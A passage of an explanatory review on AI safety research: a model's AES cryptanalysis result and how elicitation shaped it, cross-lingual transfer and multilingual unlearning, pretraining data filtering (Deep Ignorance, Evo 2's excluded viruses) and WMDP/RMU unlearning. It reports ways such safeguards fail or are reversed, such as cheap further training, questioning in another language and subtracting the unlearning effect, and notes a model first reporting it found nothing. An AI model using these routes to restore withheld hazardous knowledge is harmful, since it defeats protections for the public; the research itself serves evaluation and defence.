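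The models probably learned the subject by reading about it. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides from an August talk, states that current models have trained on the whole preprint archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Better mathematics may have helped only because the models already had this knowledge, as with the security textbooks in the earlier invented example. A developer could remove the archive from pretraining, but that might achieve less here than in the textbook example, because Mythos Preview could read published cryptography papers during the HAWK project and did an extensive literature review before finding the attack.

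### A skill that a short test would have missed

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. The AES result shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on it. Mythos Preview ended its first runs by reporting that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model could not improve on the best attacks.

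The researcher instead told the model that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote the instructions and tools for its own search to look for new ideas, and it made some progress on six rounds. The researcher then suggested trying seven. Over the next three days, the model received only three substantive messages, which told it to stop looking for easy attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for results worth publishing. It then found the Möbius Bridge and spent a few more days refining the attack. By the end, it had written about a billion tokens at a cost of roughly $100,000.

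Those messages contained no cryptography, but they encouraged the model and kept it on a target that the researcher had chosen. The tools mattered too, because the researchers' software let the model change parts of its own working loop, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). In Anthropic's published record of the session that produced the idea, the model's instructions gave it the role of an "inventor" who had to create a new family of attacks. Anthropic did not report rerunning the search without the encouragement, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the messages and how much from several more days of work.

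CryptanalysisBench isolates the effect of time better. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 algorithms, up from 42. Across the weakened and full-strength versions in Tier 2, its successes rose from 119 to 164. In most of the newly solved tasks, the model had already found the weakness during the two-hour run but didn't have time to finish the attack. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours. Even a well-designed test can therefore understate a model's ability if it ends too early.

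Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because both models' safeguards blocked the tasks. They could test Mythos 5 only through colleagues at Anthropic.

Longer tests also produce claims that people have to check. Mythos Preview took about a week to develop the AES attack, but two researchers who were not cryptography specialists needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A developer that allowed a few weeks for testing before a release could have finished the search without knowing whether the model had succeeded.

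## Training in one language and its effects in others

Arguments about by-product skills often depend on how similar two subjects are, such as programming and hacking, or mathematics and codebreaking. Human languages allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the task the same and change only the language. A model that learns a task in English and can then do it in Chinese must have learned something that doesn't depend on English words. This transfer between languages helps people whose languages have little training text. But a developer who removes dangerous material in one language may leave the knowledge available in others.

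### How a skill crosses languages

Shared vocabulary is the simplest link between training in one language and its effects in another. Models read text as tokens, and many languages have some tokens in common, such as names, numbers and borrowed words. Whatever a model learns about a shared token in one language also affects how it handles the other. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which any overlap in vocabulary improved results on tasks such as answering questions. Even false friends, which are words that look the same in two languages but mean different things, improved results.

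Parallel text, which gives the same content in two languages, could provide another link by showing the model which phrases correspond. But early research, summarized in *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), suggested that transfer doesn't depend entirely on either link. In 2019 Pires and colleagues found that multilingual BERT, an early language model, transferred skills even between languages with no words in common. The same year, Wu and Dredze showed that a model could do a task in languages very unlike the one it had learned the task in. In 2020 Conneau and colleagues found that large models develop shared representations even if nobody trains them to match translations.

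A shared representation is a pattern of internal activity that stands for the same meaning in different languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) looked for such patterns with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features. The same features represented grammatical concepts in very different languages, which suggests that models work with concepts and do not simply translate everything into English. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many features specific to a single language, mostly in the middle and late layers, and found that they influence which language the model writes in.

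In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in English on facts about invented authors. When questioned in German, the model scored 11 out of 100. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently process many of the German questions and retrieve the facts, but had trouble producing the answers in German.

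### Skills and facts

Li and colleagues also tested transfer between languages in their distillation experiments. When they trained student models only on English mathematics problems, scores on Chinese problems rose too. As with transfer between subjects, a teacher from the same original model helped more than an unrelated one, even when the unrelated one was better at mathematics. Chinese was a fairly easy case, because the students were based on models from the Chinese company Alibaba and had probably already been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

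Transfer was much weaker for a rule of grammar. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), researchers trained models on a first language and then on English text that left the rule unclear, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Without clear evidence for the rule in either language, the models scored 51% to 56% on an English grammar test, close to guessing. Evidence in German raised the score by 1.7 percentage points and evidence in Russian by 1.0, compared with 5.5 when the first language was also English.

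Facts transfer between languages less well than mathematics did, at least when the model has to answer in the new language. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught facts to models from three families, in one of 27 languages at a time, and tested them across 174 combinations of language and script. Training raised the probability that a model gave to the words of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the training language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

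*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a harder pair, English and Persian. The researchers let the model see certain people and things only in English, then asked about them in Persian. They measured 39.9% transfer and concluded that the model couldn't access most of the knowledge in Persian. The difference in script may be part of the reason. Hindi and Urdu are very similar languages with different scripts, and *One Language, Two Scripts* reports that transfer between them is possible but imperfect.

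The amount of training text in a language also affects how much carries over from one language to another. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, imitated a developer whose filter catches harmful text in English but misses it in other languages. They took 100 news stories, added a false claim to each, and trained Llama 3 8B on true articles in English and false ones in a single language. They repeated this for nine languages, then asked 100 questions about the false claims in each. The model repeated at least 60 of the claims when the question was in the same language as the false articles. When the two languages differed but both had plenty of training text, such as German and French, it often repeated more than 40.

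Hausa has much less text. A model trained on the false articles in Hausa repeated 82 of the claims when asked in Hausa, but at most 11 in any other language. Lu and Koehn also write that claims from every language came up at least 20 times in English, which contradicts the maximum of 11 for Hausa, so the exact rate for languages with little text is uncertain.

The conclusion that skills cross between languages more easily than facts is tentative, because no study here compares the two in the same model. A dangerous ability usually needs both. For instance, a model that learned in English how to search for a software flaw might also be able to do so in Hausa, but fail to recall a technical detail that it read in English.

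### Removing knowledge in one language

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Researchers have mostly developed and tested it in English. According to *μ²-Bench* (2026), Choi and colleagues showed in 2024 that unlearning with English text alone is not enough for a multilingual model.

Lu and Koehn tried to make their models forget the false claims. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. The table shows what happened when the false articles were in another language (the source language). The last column gives accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions in English, which was 0.92 before unlearning. Lu and Koehn measured this on a separate version of the model.

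| Language of unlearning | False answers in English | In the source language | In other well-resourced languages | In other low-resource languages | General English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller drop, sometimes a rise | 0.85 |
| Source language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% | 0.67 |
| 20 other languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% | – |
| English and source language | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | 0.92 |

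Unlearning in the source language had a particularly bad effect on English, in which the model gave slightly more false answers than before and became much worse at ordinary questions. Combining the two languages worked best, but a developer would have to know which language the harmful text was in. Lu and Koehn suggest identifying it by checking in which language the text is most predictable to the model. However, they tested only one source language at a time, and real harmful text may be in several.

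The increase after unlearning in 20 other languages is surprising, and later experiments mostly found partial forgetting instead. Xiang and colleagues give the clearest figures. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in one language, then tried to remove those about two of the authors. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the true one. The scores are out of 100 and are averaged over five choices of authors.

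| Language of teaching and questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English removed about half the knowledge in German and Turkish, very little in Russian and none in Chinese. Turkish is not related to English, but it uses the same alphabet. The pattern is probably because an author's name looks much the same in English, German and Turkish, and unlearning may partly teach the model to react to the name. If so, these results could exaggerate how much script matters for knowledge that doesn't involve names.

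The model that had learned the facts in English mostly kept them after unlearning in other languages, still scoring 86 after unlearning in Chinese and 76 after unlearning in German. But English knowledge was more fragile in *Multilingual Amnesia*, where Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught the model Aya-Expanse 8B the same kind of facts in ten languages at once. With one method, unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the right English answers to 20% of its earlier level, while unlearning in English cut the probability of the right Russian answers only to 38%.

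The two studies measured different things. A model can give the original wording a much lower probability and still express the fact. Some of the drop may also come from general damage to the model. After unlearning in French, Farashah and colleagues' model garbled one author's name even in English.

### The same facts in two languages

That author is the invented Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who had supposedly won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked about his awards in English, but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

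Xiang and colleagues' scores show a similar problem in the model that had learned its facts in Russian. Before unlearning, it scored 12 on the chosen facts in English and 95 in Russian. Unlearning in English lowered both scores by 10 points:

English: 12 − 10 = 2, a loss of 10 / 12 ≈ 83%

Russian: 95 − 10 = 85, a loss of 10 / 95 ≈ 11%

A tester who asked only in English would conclude that the model knew almost nothing about these authors, even though it would still give most of the facts if asked in Russian.

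Even within one language, unlearning in one script can fail to carry over to another. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn an invented author's genre using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for questions in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

To compare many languages, Skow and colleagues calculate how much of the taught knowledge is left:

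share left = (*p* after unlearning − *p* never taught) / (*p* before unlearning − *p* never taught),

where *p* is the probability of the right answer and "never taught" refers to a matching model that never learned the facts. Suppose *p* is 0.9 before unlearning, 0.3 afterward and 0.1 in the model that never learned them. The share left is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

Three unlearning methods, each applied in a single language, removed at least 97% of the knowledge in that language, but their effects in other languages varied widely. With RMU, a method proposed for removing hazardous knowledge, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and the worst language kept 75% of the knowledge on average. With GradDiff, 71% of the other languages reached 90% removal. But GradDiff often made right answers less likely than in a model that had never learned them, which can be a sign of damage.

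Unlearning in every language would be expensive, and Skow and colleagues found that it did more harm to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. They therefore tried unlearning in three languages out of six and measured how much of the targeted knowledge remained in the other three. In a set of mostly low-resource languages, the worst choice of three left about twice as much as the best. Even the best choices left between 20% and 46%.

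### Forgetting or hiding

Xiang and colleagues have evidence that their models still held much of the knowledge. They compared each model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found little change in the early and middle layers, where different languages are represented most similarly. Most of the change was in the late layers, which turn meanings into words. They then used English questions about other authors to estimate the typical effect of unlearning, and subtracted it from the model's activity. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma, and partly worked in the other languages too.

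The restored answers are stronger evidence than the layer comparison, because similar internal activity doesn't prove that a model is using the same facts. If unlearning mainly blocks the last step, from meaning to words, that would help explain why the block can fail in another language. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the Turkish example, unlearning in English halved the Turkish score even though the model could barely answer in English beforehand.

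Removing a tendency may carry over to other languages better than removing facts. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse to answer "Unknown" in English when a question invited a national stereotype. The model then chose stereotypes much less often in all the languages they tested. It only had to prefer a different answer, without losing any knowledge. A developer could therefore see a refusal policy spread from English to other languages and wrongly expect the unlearning of facts to spread as well.

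All these experiments used invented authors, fake news or stereotypes. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to dangerous knowledge, but for safety it substitutes ordinary chemistry exam questions. Real hazardous knowledge is spread over many documents and often consists of connected ideas, so it may behave differently from a fact about one author.

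### What English-only tests can miss

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that tests of advanced hacking and of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are mostly in English. The Forum, an industry body, warns that such tests may understate what a model can do when the relevant knowledge is mainly available in another language. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a difference between languages could come from the model or from the filters around it.

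For a model that hasn't been through unlearning, English is probably the best single language to test in, since most models are trained on more English text than text in any other language. Some evidence suggests this also holds after unlearning. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) measured how much knowledge persisted in languages left out of the unlearning, once it was no longer accessible in a language that the unlearning had covered. Of the eight languages, English had the lowest persistence score, at 0.05, and Bengali the highest, at 0.20. But that unlearning covered several languages. When a developer has unlearned only in English, an English test checks the language where removal is most likely to have worked.

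Government institutes have run three joint exercises relevant to this topic. The institutes belong to a network founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The first exercise, in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to Korea's AI Safety Institute, it showed that multilingual testing was feasible but the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

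The second exercise tested how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 responded to potentially harmful requests in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. But on requests involving private information, one model's acceptable rate was about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

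Automated marking was less reliable in some languages than in others. The institutes had another language model mark the same responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Translating an English test and marking it automatically could therefore produce a misleading score, even if the translation is good. The results come from one run per language and few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

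In the third exercise, the institutes tested models as agents that use tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more than in other languages overall. The two models used to grade the agents disagreed with people in 23% and 28% of cases. In another part, which measured hacking skill, the institutes varied settings such as the number of attempts and the token limit, but not the language.

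The multilingual parts of the second and third exercises therefore measured how safely models behave, and provide little evidence on whether dangerous skills differ by language. Extending the skill tests to other languages would take people who are fluent in the language and expert in a field such as biology, and the Frontier Model Forum describes such people as scarce. Testers could start by asking questions in several languages and accepting answers in any of them. Skow and colleagues' models gained about five times as much when only the question was in a new language as when the answer had to be in that language too, so testers who require one language throughout could mistake poor writing for missing knowledge.

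## Leaving biological data out of training: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, while data filtering removes documents on a subject before training. Filtering can also show how much of a skill is a by-product of training on other subjects. Researchers can train one model on all the data and another on the same data minus one subject. Whatever the second model can still do in that subject must come from the rest of its training.

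Most of the experiments below are about biology, partly because some developers already leave biological data out of training for safety. The experiments measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as answering exam-style questions or making predictions about proteins, so they don't directly show whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### A filter in two stages

A large training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computing power per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the subject to be withheld. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. A classifier, a small language model trained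 to sort documents, then identifies which of the rest are really about the subject. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing power that training required.

In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably larger in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer. The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. With the classifier added at a lenient setting, the filter removed 0.94%.

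O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of specialist and instructional material. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to replace the text that was filtered out, so every model had the same amount of training.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a proxy benchmark that measures harmless knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used it in two forms. In one, the model is given four possible answers together and picks one. In the other, it is never given the answers together, and the testers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either form. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

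| Filter | Documents removed, main and final stage | Answers shown together | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in final stage | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely changed the general scores. Its effect on the proxy benchmark depends on the form of the test. The share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that the filter removed is

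share removed = (unfiltered − filtered) / (unfiltered − 25).

The keyword list alone removed the whole advantage (11.9 / 11.3) when the testers scored answers separately, but only 42% of it (7.6 / 18.0) when the model saw the answers together.

It is unclear why so much of the advantage survived in the second case. One likely reason is that models use clues in the wording of the options. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. Knowledge of ordinary biology might also help a model rule out wrong options, in which case some of the remaining score is a real by-product of learning ordinary biology.

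### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the subject that had been filtered out. They report that the models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

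This resistance is strong only by comparison. The added text amounts to about 0.06% of the original training, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be a greater obstacle than the computing. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to collect.

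A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the defenses worked when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

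Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search for what it lacks, as Mythos Preview did when it read cryptography papers during the HAWK project. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. They also suggest that developers who keep a model on their own servers could use this weakness by storing the sensitive material in a separate library and letting the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

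### Harms that filtering does not address

Two other groups had filtered toxic or other harmful writing from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior. The groups suggested that a model has to understand bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to tendencies, such as writing abuse or going along with a harmful request. A model needs no precise knowledge to do these things, so removing documents does little to prevent them. They argue that scientific and engineering facts are different because they are precise and come from a small part of the training data.

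Deep Ignorance presents this as a hypothesis, and its experiment tested only one side of it, on models much weaker than the best at the time. The hypothesis fits the research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training changed a model's tendencies more than its abilities.

### Removing words and separating subjects

Models can also learn useful knowledge from documents about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either miss such fragments or discard a lot of harmless text with them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual words and phrases instead. Neil Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford led the work on GPT-2.

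Their aim was to withhold medicine but keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of filtering words. With masking, the model reads the medical words but gets no training in predicting them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. To express the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

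slowdown = (computing power used for the filtered model) / (computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same result).

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with word removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Word filtering lowered biology scores slightly but did not lower scores in other subjects.

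One worry about filtering is that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognize the questions it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer the rest. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

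In an August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Rathi and Radford cite the study and describe the method as highly effective.

If a developer wants to give only some users access to a restricted subject, filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this. The model has a main network and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training steers most of what the model learns about a subject into that subject's module, which the developer can later switch off. In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the method came close to matching separately filtered models. For five combinations, it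 used a fifth of the compute needed to train the filtered models.

A simpler experiment from the same paper shows how much a model can learn about a subject from text about other subjects. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain themes. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted those stories as well as an unfiltered model does after 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their words and plots with other stories, so filtering them out withheld only what was particular to them.

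### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

A genome language model learns from DNA instead of words. DNA is a long sequence of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, and the model learns to predict the next letter. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and NVIDIA developed with several universities, learned from about 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Evolution tends to preserve sequences that work, so a mutation to which the model assigns a low probability is often harmful. Scientists can use these probabilities to look for mutations that cause disease. The model can also write new sequences.

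Evo 2's makers left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Anyone can download the model, and they did not want it to spread the ability to design viruses that harm people. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which may be useful for treating infections that antibiotics can't cure. A version of Evo 2 trained further on these viruses later designed new ones, and 16 of the 285 that scientists tested worked.

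Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an article about the model's first year, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When the institute tried to make the model generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how well Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses by their effects in laboratory experiments. The model scored 0.034 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

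### Whether the excluded ability returns

Wei and colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its makers had left out. Its score rose to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose makers had not excluded such viruses. The improvement in predicting sequences carried over to closely related viruses missing from the new data, but much less to more distant ones.

Black, Hanke and colleagues got a weaker result in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They also gave Evo 2 further training on human viruses, then tested it on mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, which they had left out of that training. The model scored 0.59 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a specialized tool scored 0.8. Evo 2 did no better than guessing before this training, or after further training on viruses that infect bacteria, so learning about those viruses did not help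 it with the human virus on this task. Computing limits forced Black and colleagues to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

Wei and colleagues also argue that some of the ability was in Evo 2 all along. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations. It scored 0.159 without any further training of Evo 2 itself. But the probe had learned from laboratory results on viral mutations, so part of its success came from those results. Wei and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate the two. The best probe they trained on Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, did well enough that Evo 2's score was only 52.8% higher:

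0.159 / 1.528 ≈ 0.104.

By simple subtraction, only about a third of the probe's score depended on Evo 2's knowledge of DNA. The model probably had some relevant knowledge, but the rise from 0.034 to 0.159 greatly exaggerates how much. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say that the model cannot readily be exploited for harm.

These results don't show how much Evo 2 lost through the exclusion, because nobody has trained a matching Evo 2 with the viruses included. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with smaller models trained on proteins. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, but trained each version only once.

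From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral data in training and by 0.071 without it. Models trained without viral data therefore made about 36% of the improvement (0.071 / 0.196), though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. By the definition used earlier, that part is a by-product of training on other proteins. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models made 99% of the improvement, so the filter did almost no damage there.

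Filtering hurt predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins are stable. That makes sense, since every protein has to hold its shape and a model can learn the general rules from non-viral ones. Learning about one family of viruses helped little with others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families, the model became worse mainly at those.

Further training on viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. Training only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which no filter on viruses would have removed, closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The unfiltered model also improved when it got the same extra training, so it stayed clearly ahead.

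Researchers disagree about whether skills lost through data filtering are harder to restore in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the training needed, as a share of the original training, grew with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in language models. Both groups agree that someone with the right data can restore the skills.

Such findings have shifted attention to the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much they could contribute to dangerous abilities in AI models, and also proposes rules for newly created data. The lack of transfer between virus families suggests that such controls could work for data that is not yet public, though they can do little about sequences that already are. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk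 Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse open biological models but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help such people undo the filtering, so lack of skill may not hold them back for long.

### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave documents that imply it. In an early demonstration, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training document had named it. The prompt did not include the distances, so the model must have combined them during training. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

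That training set consisted entirely of clues to the answer. In ordinary pretraining, clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences, which probably makes the fact much harder to infer.

Later filtering experiments give some indirect evidence. Rathi and Radford, citing Treutlein and colleagues, explained that masking words might be weaker than removing them because a model that can still read the masked words may learn about them from context. Removal was stronger, as restoring a model's medical knowledge took about four times as much text after removal as after masking.

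*Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, reports that filtered models did no better than guessing when the testers scored answers separately, so they had not worked out the missing facts from the other 90% or so of the documents. But O'Brien and colleagues did not check whether those documents implied the answers, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to infer them. Black and colleagues suggest that more capable biological models might fill such gaps, as one protein-structure model did when researchers withheld part of its training data.

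### Which skills a filter can withhold

The idea that facts come from few documents suggests that developers can withhold facts that appear in few places, but can't easily withhold skills that a model assembles from common material. The proxy benchmark results and the lack of transfer between virus families support the claim about facts. The children's stories support the claim about skills, because the other stories contained most of what a model needed for the missing themes.

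Medicine fits the rule less well. It is a large subject that comes up in all kinds of writing, yet Rathi and Radford's models scored near guessing on medical exams. Rarity seems to matter less than whether a filter can distinguish the relevant text from text that the model needs for other work. Medical terms are fairly easy to recognize, and a model can do most other tasks without them. The steps of debugging a program are also common, but a coding model needs to learn them.

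Developers have some choice in how much to filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only biology with a stricter one that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects. The stricter filter leaves less material from which a model could infer the missing biology, but it also removes a great deal of useful knowledge.

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models grow. This is encouraging, but the filtered models also kept improving, though more slowly. Safety depends on whether a filtered model eventually reaches a dangerous level of skill, which is hard to judge from these three studies because their largest model had only 5 billion parameters.

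Commercial developers disclose little about what they leave out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves filters for specific harms to the future.

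The second half of the rule matters most for hacking, where it has hardly been tested. Claude Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, but its training data probably included security writing. Roland and colleagues withheld cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well their models predicted such papers, and a model could be bad at that and still find flaws in code. To test the rule properly, researchers could train coding models with and without security writing, as in the invented example of the textbooks, and compare how well they write exploits. The models would have to program well enough for the one trained on security writing to succeed, which would make the experiment far more expensive than any of these studies.

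## Removing a skill after training: the WMDP unlearning experiments

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to train a new model from scratch to use data filtering. Unlearning costs far less, and the developer can use it on a skill that nobody expected. But the developer has to supply examples of what the model should lose, and these are hard to identify for a skill that came from learning ordinary programming.

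Much of the evidence comes from WMDP, the proxy benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. The paper that introduced WMDP also presented RMU, an unlearning method that researchers still compare new methods with.

### Questions close to the danger

A public test of how to make a weapon would help people make one. So for *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about less sensitive knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. (These are not the Li and Pan who trained models on mathematics and puzzles.) Specialists in biology, computer security and chemistry first worked out how an attacker might proceed. They then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know before a hazardous step, about neighboring topics, or about single components of an attack.

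In computer security, for example, it is safe for everyone to know that ransomware is a type of malware, while knowing how to attack a power grid is hazardous. WMDP tests knowledge between these two levels, including reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The hope is that a model that loses this intermediate knowledge will also be unable to help with the hazardous level.

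At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and two more looked for sensitive information in the biology and chemistry questions. The first release of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and the final version has 3,668. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), 1,987 of these are about computer security, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry.

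Li and colleagues checked whether the questions are a good proxy by testing two models on 122 biology questions they had removed for being too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the method. The check covered only biology.

A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know the basics probably can't help an attacker much, but a model that knows them may still be unable to combine them into a working attack. WMDP doesn't measure the ability to combine them, which is much of what a developer would want to remove in the case of a by-product skill such as exploit writing.

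### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token as text passes through its layers. If the activations in an early layer make no sense, the later layers can't do much with them. The method has six steps:

1. Collect a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set was a collection of the research papers behind the questions. For computer security, it was relevant passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was Wikipedia articles. The benchmark's own questions were in neither set.
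2. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and train the other.
3. Pick a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keep it for the whole of training.
4. Run forget text through the trained copy and measure how far its activations are from *c* × *u*, where *c* is a number that sets how large the target is.
5. Run retain text through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are.
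6. Adjust the trained copy to make a weighted sum of the two distances smaller, then repeat with new text.

That weighted sum is the loss:

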